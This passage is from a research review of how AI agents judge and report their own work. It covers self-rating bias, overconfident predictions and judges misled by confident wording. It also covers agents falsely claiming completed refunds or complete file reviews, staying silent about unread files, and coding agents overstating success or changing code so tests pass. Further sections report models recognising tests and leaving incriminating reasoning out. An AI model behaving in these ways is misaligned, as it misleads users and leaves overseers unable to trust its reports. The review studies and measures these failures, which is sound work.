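- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers also varied whether the patch was the model's own or came from elsewhere. The patch's text stays the same across formats, so its style cannot explain any difference between them.

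The test of code correctness used bug reports from real software projects, favouring ones that a weaker model had failed to fix. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. In a fresh context, models ranked correct patches above incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when they rated their own patch in the same turn they wrote it, and to 0.92 when they had written it in a previous turn. The chance of ranking an incorrect patch above a correct one therefore rose from about 1% to 11% and 8%, respectively. Ratings rose most for incorrect patches, perhaps because correct ones were already rated highly. This is especially harmful when the rating decides whether work is accepted, because the patches that should be rejected are the ones most overrated.

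The effect mostly appeared only when the model had written the patch itself and the patch was in the model's own turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its judge only on other models' stored patches could therefore miss the problem. In safety-related settings, models also often rated their own risky actions as less risky than they rated the same actions in a fresh context. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room for hidden reasoning did not consistently help.

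Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. A second experiment by Chae and colleagues with their story selections seems to contradict this. Selections labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labeled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's.

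The two results are closer than they look, because a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of a seven-point scale and half a point is 5% of a ten-point one. Story ideas also leave more room for taste than code does. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered the feasibility score. Telling a model who wrote the work can therefore shift its rating a little, at least on matters of taste. But deleting the author's name from the prompt will not remove the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found, which comes from where the work appears in the conversation.

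Nobody has established why the position matters. Khullar and colleagues suggest that earlier output acts like a commitment, much as people defend choices they have already made. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related failure. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led to more corrections, so the models had the ability but often did not use it. The paper links this to training text that contains few examples of a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it.

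The obvious remedy is to have the model review its work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that one review in a new session beat repeated review in the original session, although the two also differed in the language of the review.

### Predicting success before, during and after the work

Reviewing work in a fresh context does not guarantee a sound verdict. Kaddour and colleagues used new agents as reviewers, so none was rating work from its own earlier turn, but the reviewers were still far too confident. The researchers also asked agents for predictions before any work began, when they could only read the task and the existing code. In another version of the final review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. The table shows average predictions, with the AUROC in brackets.

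| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | After the work, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini's reviewers predicted a 77% success rate, but only 22% of the patches worked. For all three models, predictions made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but they are all in the same direction.

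Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs brought every model's predictions closer to its success rate. In a task for an online library, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would leave the new information out of the result. The patch failed. But lower predictions are not necessarily better informed. GPT-5.2 Codex became more pessimistic about all patches, lowering its estimates by 11 points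 for those that worked and 12 for those that failed. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failed ones, and Claude by 8 and 16, though these differences could be due to chance. The extra checking raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Self-preference does not explain this overconfidence. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's, and both gave GPT's patches a higher chance of success than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches did succeed more often in the full study.

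Fresh-context judges in Khullar and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.99, while the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study did little better than guessing. The models and prompts differed, but so did the work being reviewed. Kaddour and colleagues used tasks whose solutions average 107 changed lines across four files, and a mistake in such a patch is harder to find. Moving the review to a new conversation removes one source of leniency, but it does not make errors easier to find.

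Predictions made during the work are no more reliable. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents assess runs in progress, confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. It fell by similar amounts whether the run eventually succeeded or failed, so a drop in confidence was little use as a signal to stop. Only Gemini's estimates became clearly more useful for distinguishing successful runs from failing ones.

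In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked through software tasks. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working model after each tool call, while Kaddour and colleagues told an agent to evaluate a run in progress. Self-attribution bias could explain part of the difference, but neither study tested this.

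Overconfidence also occurs outside programming. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 points. Asking agents for more detailed reports of their uncertainty lowered average success from 28.6% to 27.0%.

Experience can help if the model learns the real results of its work. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, each of which earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to do any given job, and it learned the result of every job it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half the jobs and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model remained overconfident, and those that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious.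 They improved little at telling which jobs they could do.

Training on outcomes has had a stronger effect, at least in a small model. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in a text-based household game for confidence that matched the result. Its calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and it completed no fewer tasks. This training requires a large supply of tasks with known outcomes, which many long-running agents lack.

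### From one verdict to many cycles

Most of these experiments end after one piece of work and one verdict. Khullar and colleagues state that they did not study agents working over many turns or the effect of compacting a long transcript, and either could change the result. If an agent reads its earlier patch in a file after a context reset, the patch no longer appears in its own previous turn, and self-attribution bias might weaken. But the handoff notes might also contain a verdict from before the reset, when the bias was at full strength, and the agent could accept it without checking.

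None of these experiments had an agent choose between successive versions of its own work. In a loop, the gate usually compares the new version with the last accepted one, and after a few cycles the agent has written much of both. A preference for its own text would not lead it to favour the newer version. The bias would produce false progress only if the agent favoured its latest change in particular, perhaps because its reasons for that change are still in context.

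The error rates also don't show how mistakes combine across repeated reviews. Suppose a judge misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, three reviews will all miss the bug in 0.8% of cases. If it misses the bug because of a misunderstanding that it repeats in every review, the figure stays at 20%. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one verdict per patch.

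The models in the job experiment learned from external results. An agent that relies on its own verdicts sees only a growing list of successes, which could make it more confident without making it any better. To test whether self-ratings rise this way, researchers would need to follow the same piece of work through many rounds and score it independently each time.

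## False claims of completion

An agent's final report contains statements of fact as well as the agent's opinion of its own work. The agent may state, for example, that a refund went through or that it read every file, and researchers can check such claims against a database or log. Published rates of false reports vary widely, partly because the agents and tasks differ and partly because researchers divide by different totals.

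### Refunds that exist only in the agent's message

Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one.

The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" indicated a false success, in which the agent claims to have completed a task it failed. Phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" indicated an honest failure. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases with both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of the 200 failures checked. Because the method relies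 on phrases, it can also count a truthful report of one completed step in a failed task as a false success.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

Someone who relies on such an agent needs a different figure, the share of its completion claims that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, that share is 616 out of 8,762, or 7%. It is higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

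Measuring false successes as a share of failures can also make a better agent look worse. Suppose one agent fails 10 of 100 tasks and falsely reports success on 5 of them, while another fails 40 and falsely reports success on 12. The first agent has the higher share, 50% against 30%, but misleads fewer customers. The same caution applies to comparing models in Advani's data, where false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, the Qwen model used this reasoning to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

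In telecom, agents admitted most of their failures. The simulated customer in this domain can also check the state of the system, so a customer whose phone still doesn't work can say so before the agent closes the conversation. The low rate of false successes fits the idea that independent checking prevents them. But telecom also involves different tasks, such as troubleshooting a device, and agents may describe the results in words that the phrase lists don't cover. Only one domain had a customer who could check, it produced just 15 false successes, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by running the same tasks with a customer who can check and with one who can't.

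Advani found a much higher rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This is a poor estimate of how often current agents make false claims. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much older than those in the customer-service runs. The figure also covers only the two agent designs that ever reported failure, and it leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status.

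On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of the false claims followed runs in which the agent had mostly looked things up and changed little. Agents may be more likely to stop early when a task looks simple.

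### Judges misled by confident wording

A team could ask another model to read each run and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tried this with five models on 295 customer-service runs. Each judge worked under five sets of instructions:

- Read the whole run.
- Read everything except the agent's final message.
- Check five specific signs of completion.
- Read only the customer's requests and the output of the tools.
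- Go through the run turn by turn before deciding.

None of the 25 combinations had an AUROC above 0.65 for separating false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the final message. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own task specification.

Confident wording explains part of this failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with admissions of failure, whatever the outcome. But most of the judges improved only slightly, if at all, when the final message was missing, so its wording cannot be the whole explanation. The judges may also have been poor at comparing the details of the customer's request with what the agent did. All five models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

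Advani also reports that judges reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this result is weaker evidence than it seems. All 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an admission of failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and had an AUROC of 0.5.

Simple word-count classifiers did better on the customer-service runs. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to unusual ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false successes. On tasks outside the training data, two versions had AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.85. A 184-million-parameter neural network did no better. If a team could review 10% of all runs by hand, the classifier's picks would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's picks. Half of the classifier's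 picks would be false alarms.

These classifiers learn the language agents use in a particular domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to about 0.8. Advani also rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both the classifiers and the judges in 20 to 25% of cases. A loop that used such a classifier to decide which changes to accept could favour those with reassuring descriptions.

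### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their actions, because the final state of a database does not show whether an agent took every step it described. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for each job fitted in the models' context windows. The agents had instructions to report how they had scoped the review.

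Under the researchers' definition, an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, for example by claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on intent to mislead or on the quality of the review. The researchers also used a lenient standard for reading, counting a file as read if a single line found only in that file had appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even among the runs that met this standard for every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

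Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews, or 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In 213 it didn't mention the unread files, and in 152 it disclosed them. Smyth and colleagues count silence as misleading but not as overclaiming, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all reviews, ended in a misleading report.

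The table shows some of the models, each with 100 runs, and the total for all 12.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

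The ranking of models changes if silence about an incomplete review counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete ones, the lowest rate of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59%. But Grok didn't mention the gap in another 66%, whereas Opus always did or made an explicit false claim. With silence included, Opus has the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59%, and Grok's rate is 76%. Counting silence seems fair here because the agents were instructed to report the scope of the review, but it would be a harsher standard for agents without that instruction.

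Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it.

False claims of a complete review also hid missed defects from users. Each set of files contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The misses came mainly from unread lines, not from the claim itself, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

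In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that each take on part of a job. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One possible reason is that the main agent relies on summaries and lacks information about which files its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

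These rates come from demanding tasks, which the researchers designed mainly by repeatedly testing Claude Opus. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so agents with shorter or easier jobs would probably leave fewer files unread.

### False claims in everyday programming

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They started with cases in which a user challenged a claim in the agent's report and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They checked each claim against the record of the work and classified 339 of them by type. Some claims fit more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

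| Type | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without ruling out other causes. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a new fix was running well, but the health check had covered an older version. |

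Agents often overstated their success after doing real work. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin froze as soon as the user tried it. In 110 of the 235 cases of overstated success, part of the required work was missing or wrong. In most of the others, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle, or the agent treated a successful intermediate step as proof of the final result.

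The 69.3% is a share of the false claims that users noticed and agents later admitted, not of all reports. Users are likely to notice when a feature doesn't work, but they may never question a wrong explanation for a bug that has disappeared, so the sample may contain too many cases of overstated success. It also excludes false claims that the agent continued to defend, as well as 56 claims that the records could not settle. The programmers were early adopters working on public projects, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no logs.

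To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 435 work reports, whether or not the user had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. A single wrong number in the report on an otherwise successful job counts toward this rate, so it is not comparable with the 6% of customer-service runs that ended in a false success.

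When users challenged a claim, resolving the problem typically took three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. In an unattended run, no user can object, and the next cycle may start from the false report.

A judge can catch many of these claims if it checks them one by one. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that identifies each checkable claim in a report and compares it with the record of the work. In one case, an agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The detector flagged the claim because the code used a "Load more" button instead. Across 2,356 claims, the detector caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model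 whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, but the two tests differ in more than the age of the models. Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, and their decisions were compared with the correct answer from a database. Yang and colleagues' detector had to find claims that people reading the same records had already identified as false or unsupported. The evaluation left out claims that the records could not settle, so the detector may miss errors that only an outside measurement would reveal.

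### A false belief, a guess or a misreport

A false claim of completion can arise in at least three ways:

- False belief: the agent's evidence points to success, but the evidence is misleading. For example, all the tests pass because none of them covers the fault.
- Unverified guess: the agent presents something as fact without evidence that settles it. For example, it reports that a fix works without running the program.
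- Misreport: the agent's own record contradicts the claim. For example, it says it read a file that it never opened.

Better tests reduce false beliefs. Guesses are easier to spot if the agent has to give its evidence for each claim. The agent with the plugin, for instance, could have reported that the plugin started in isolation but that it had not yet tested the plugin in the full program. A script can check for misreported actions by comparing the report with the log, without judging the quality of the work.

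Advani's comparison cannot separate these causes because it uses only the agent's claim and the final outcome, which can be identical in all three cases. Smyth and colleagues can identify misreports because each agent's context showed which files had been opened. Yang and colleagues distinguished claims that the record contradicted from claims that went beyond it, which helps separate misreports from guesses. But they grouped their results by the subject of the error, so the 235 cases of overstated success include both misreports and guesses.

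None of these studies establishes that an agent meant to deceive. An agent that reads dozens of files can lose track of one it skipped, and its claim to have read them all would still be a misreport. Smyth and colleagues use a definition that doesn't depend on intent, which makes their count more reliable but doesn't show what caused the misreports.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to false claims of completion. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review study came out after that change, yet 94% of their reports on incomplete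 reviews were misleading. The study did not test whether training caused this.

### What developers find before release

Developers now test their own models for false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false statements about what the model did, what it verified and which tools it had. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needed to search for information but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally adds to discourage deception, and it does not expect the rates on the coding tasks to match those in ordinary use.

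Later models did not continue this improvement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A test that counts only explicit false claims would miss these omissions.

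Anthropic has measured how often models write dishonest summaries of coding sessions in which tests fail and features are missing. The rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. Yet in the study by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews, or 75%. A model can be honest about failures it has seen and still give a false account of how much it checked, because failed tests leave visible evidence in the session, whereas a model that skips a file has to notice something it did not do.

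Low rates in such tests may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi quotes a similar OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

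A model's written reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from a misreport, for example if the model writes that it is skipping a step and then reports the step as complete. But the reasoning does not always contain such an admission. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Penalising a model for such admissions could make this worse, because the model might learn to leave them out and still skip the step.

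## Weak self-made checks and errors carried forward

An agent can accurately report everything it did and still be wrong about the result because its tests passed despite a fault. Coding agents often write their own tests, so a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests. In a long run, the agent then builds later work on the faulty code.

### How a wrong program passes its own tests

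Suppose an online shop asks an agent for this rule: take 10% off the price of the goods if they cost $100 or more, then add shipping. The agent misreads the rule and applies both the $100 threshold and the discount to the whole bill:

```
def price(goods, shipping):
    bill = goods + shipping
    if bill >= 100:
        bill = bill * 0.9
    return bill
```

It then writes three tests and works out the expected answers from its own reading of the rule.

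| Goods | Shipping | Answer the test expects | Answer the code gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0 | $108 | $108 | $108 |
| $50 | $10 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| $95 | $10 | $94.50 | $94.50 | $105 |

All three tests pass. The first two would pass under either reading. The third covers a case where the readings differ, but its expected answer is wrong in the same way as the code. Tests like these can catch a crash or an arithmetic error, but writing more of them would not catch the misreading.

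The agent records "discount done, all tests pass", and the harness starts the next cycle, perhaps with an empty context window. The next task is to write a message telling customers how much more they must spend to get the discount, so the agent looks up the rule in the existing code. For $80 of goods and $10 of shipping, the message says to spend another $10 when the correct amount is $20, and the new tests pass too. If a later agent corrects the price function, the third of the old tests fails, which makes the correction look like the error.

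### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when agents work this way without supervision. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each chain rebuilds changes that the projects' developers made. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, along with the code left by the previous request, and submits its work when it judges the request complete. A separate program then runs the developers' hidden tests. The agent never receives the result, and the next request follows even if the last one failed.

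Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models, with eight attempts per chain of requests. They report two success rates that measure different things: agents completed 95% of single requests when they started from verified code, and 51% of whole chains ended with a project that passed every hidden test.

An agent that completes each request with probability 0.95 and never repairs a failure would complete a chain of 20 requests 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents did better because they sometimes repaired an earlier fault before the chain ended.

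| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Single requests completed, starting from verified code | 95% |
| Whole chains expected at 95% per request, without repairs | 36% |
| Whole chains with no failure at any point | 39% |
| Whole chains whose final version passes every hidden test | 51% |
| Chains completed in at least one of eight attempts | 71% |

Most of the apparent collapse is therefore ordinary compounding. For each model, a constant failure rate over 20 requests predicts the share of first attempts without any failure to within three percentage points. This agreement does not show whether one error leads to others, because the 39% includes only chains with no failures and is unaffected by what happens after a chain's first failure.

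On first attempts, the agent left every test passing in 73% of requests and introduced a new failure in 8.6%. In another 18%, it added no new failure but left an old one in place. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again, usually within one or two requests, and failures that lasted longer tended to remain.

Some of these failures were not the agents' fault. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the hidden tests. Two AI judges attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Still, another model or another attempt had passed the tests for 96% of the failed requests when starting from correct code.

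### Whether one mistake leads to another

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether errors spread by comparing requests that followed an undetected failure with requests that followed a verified success. Across five models, the code failed the new request's own tests 22 to 30% of the time after a failure and 4 to 17% after a success. Hard requests may come in clusters, which could also explain the difference, so they had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

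| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after the agent's own undetected mistake | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

For GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, the broken code clearly made the next request harder. For Fable 5, half of the original 18-point gap came from the difficulty of the requests, and the rest could be chance. Faults in the code caused the problem, rather than the agents' programming style. When every earlier request had passed its tests, agents did only about one point worse on their own code than on the developers' code.

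In one chain, GPT-5.6 undid part of its own work while extending cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three labels that a programmer can place above a function, each of which turns the function into a command. The agent's version passed. Request 9, in a new conversation, asked it to let programmers combine the labels. The agent checked the project's history for older behaviour it should preserve and concluded that there was none, because the labels had only just been added. After its rewrite, the combined labels worked, but two of the three no longer did anything on their own. All 41 visible application tests passed because none of them covered a label used alone. The fault remained until the end of the chain.

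Request 9 did not mention labels used alone, and half of all graded attempts at it failed. But damage to earlier work was common. In 38.5% of chains with a failure, the first failure broke only earlier work, and the new feature passed all its tests. An agent that checks only what it has just built would miss all of these failures.

### What a passing test run was worth

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions in BOBA-Bench. Of the submissions whose last test run passed, 8.3% still failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply that about 9% of submissions without a passing run failed, so a pass was almost no evidence that the work was correct. Testing may still have helped, since agents can fix the faults their tests reveal before submitting, which leaves only the faults the tests missed.

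In a separate sample of 300 undetected failures, Cuadron and Gupta found at least 43 in which the agent had already seen, by name, one of the tests its submission would fail, and had last described that test as failing. Better tests would not have helped in those cases, because the agent submitted despite the failing result.

Self-written tests can also reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a request without seeing an implementation. Depending on the model, 13 to 84% of the test suites rejected an incorrect program, and only 30 to 56% accepted the developers' correct one. An agent that trusted such tests would often try to fix code that already worked. The 13 to 84% range is uncertain because it comes from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

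Outdated tests caused this in another project, lkml. Earlier requests had changed an output format, but the project's visible tests still expected the old one. While adding an unrelated function, Claude Fable 5 noticed two failing tests and changed the format back so that all 87 would pass. This broke features from requests 2 and 3, which worked again only after request 7.

### What agents missed in code review

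Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents could find these mistakes as reviewers. They collected 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run tests, but on average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

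| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs in which it accepted only the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more faults than Claude Opus 5.5 mainly because it rejected more submissions overall, both correct and faulty. Even Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models at telling good code from bad, would raise many false alarms in normal work, where most submissions are correct. If 8.6% of submissions were wrong, as in the chains, only about one in five of the submissions Opus 5.5 rejected would be wrong.

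These were hard cases because every wrong implementation contained an error its author had missed. Some failed only because they broke an earlier feature, which a reviewer may not notice when looking at a single request. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models find ordinary bugs, but they suggest that a reviewer of similar ability will miss much of what the author missed.

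The three GPT reviewers were also more lenient with their own code, even though nothing identified the author. They accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52% of those written by other models. They also accepted more of their own correct code, so they were not simply better at judging familiar work.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then ran the chains again with one change. If any of the first 19 requests left a hidden test failing, the agent received a message that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work before the next request. The message did not say what was wrong.

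Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. The share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30% to 28–60%, depending on the model. But repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature ever broke, by 3 to 9 points. Each repair started in a new conversation, without the reasoning behind the original work.

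In a related experiment, five models received the message in the conversation where they had made the mistake. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time, about as often as after work that was correct from the start. After an unsuccessful repair, it failed 23 to 31% of the time. Easier faults are more likely to be repaired, which could explain part of this difference. Three of the models also continued from the same broken code in a new conversation without the message. They did no better than before, so the improvement came from being told that something was wrong.

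Both models repaired more of their failures when the feedback was more specific. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failures in one attempt when the message listed the failing tests, compared with 17% when the message indicated only that verification had failed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 37% and 13%. Repeating the vaguer message up to four times did not close the gap for either model.

### How often agents notice their first mistake

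Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for where long runs go wrong. They collected 2,518 runs on software projects, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, which they defined as the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from any solution. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 78 types and looked for signs that the agent had noticed its first mistake.

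In 69.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never solved the task. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice had usually received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Wrong steps also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3% of the time in software tasks and 5% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the figures were 40% and 58%. One mistake did not necessarily cause the next, because hard tasks produce more mistakes of every kind and a single bad plan can last for several steps. However, the judges attributed most wrong actions, such as invalid commands, to an earlier mistake, while they found no earlier cause for most reasoning errors. An agent that responds only to the latest error message may therefore leave the original mistake in place.

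In 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own, so the problem was rarely visible at the end of the run.

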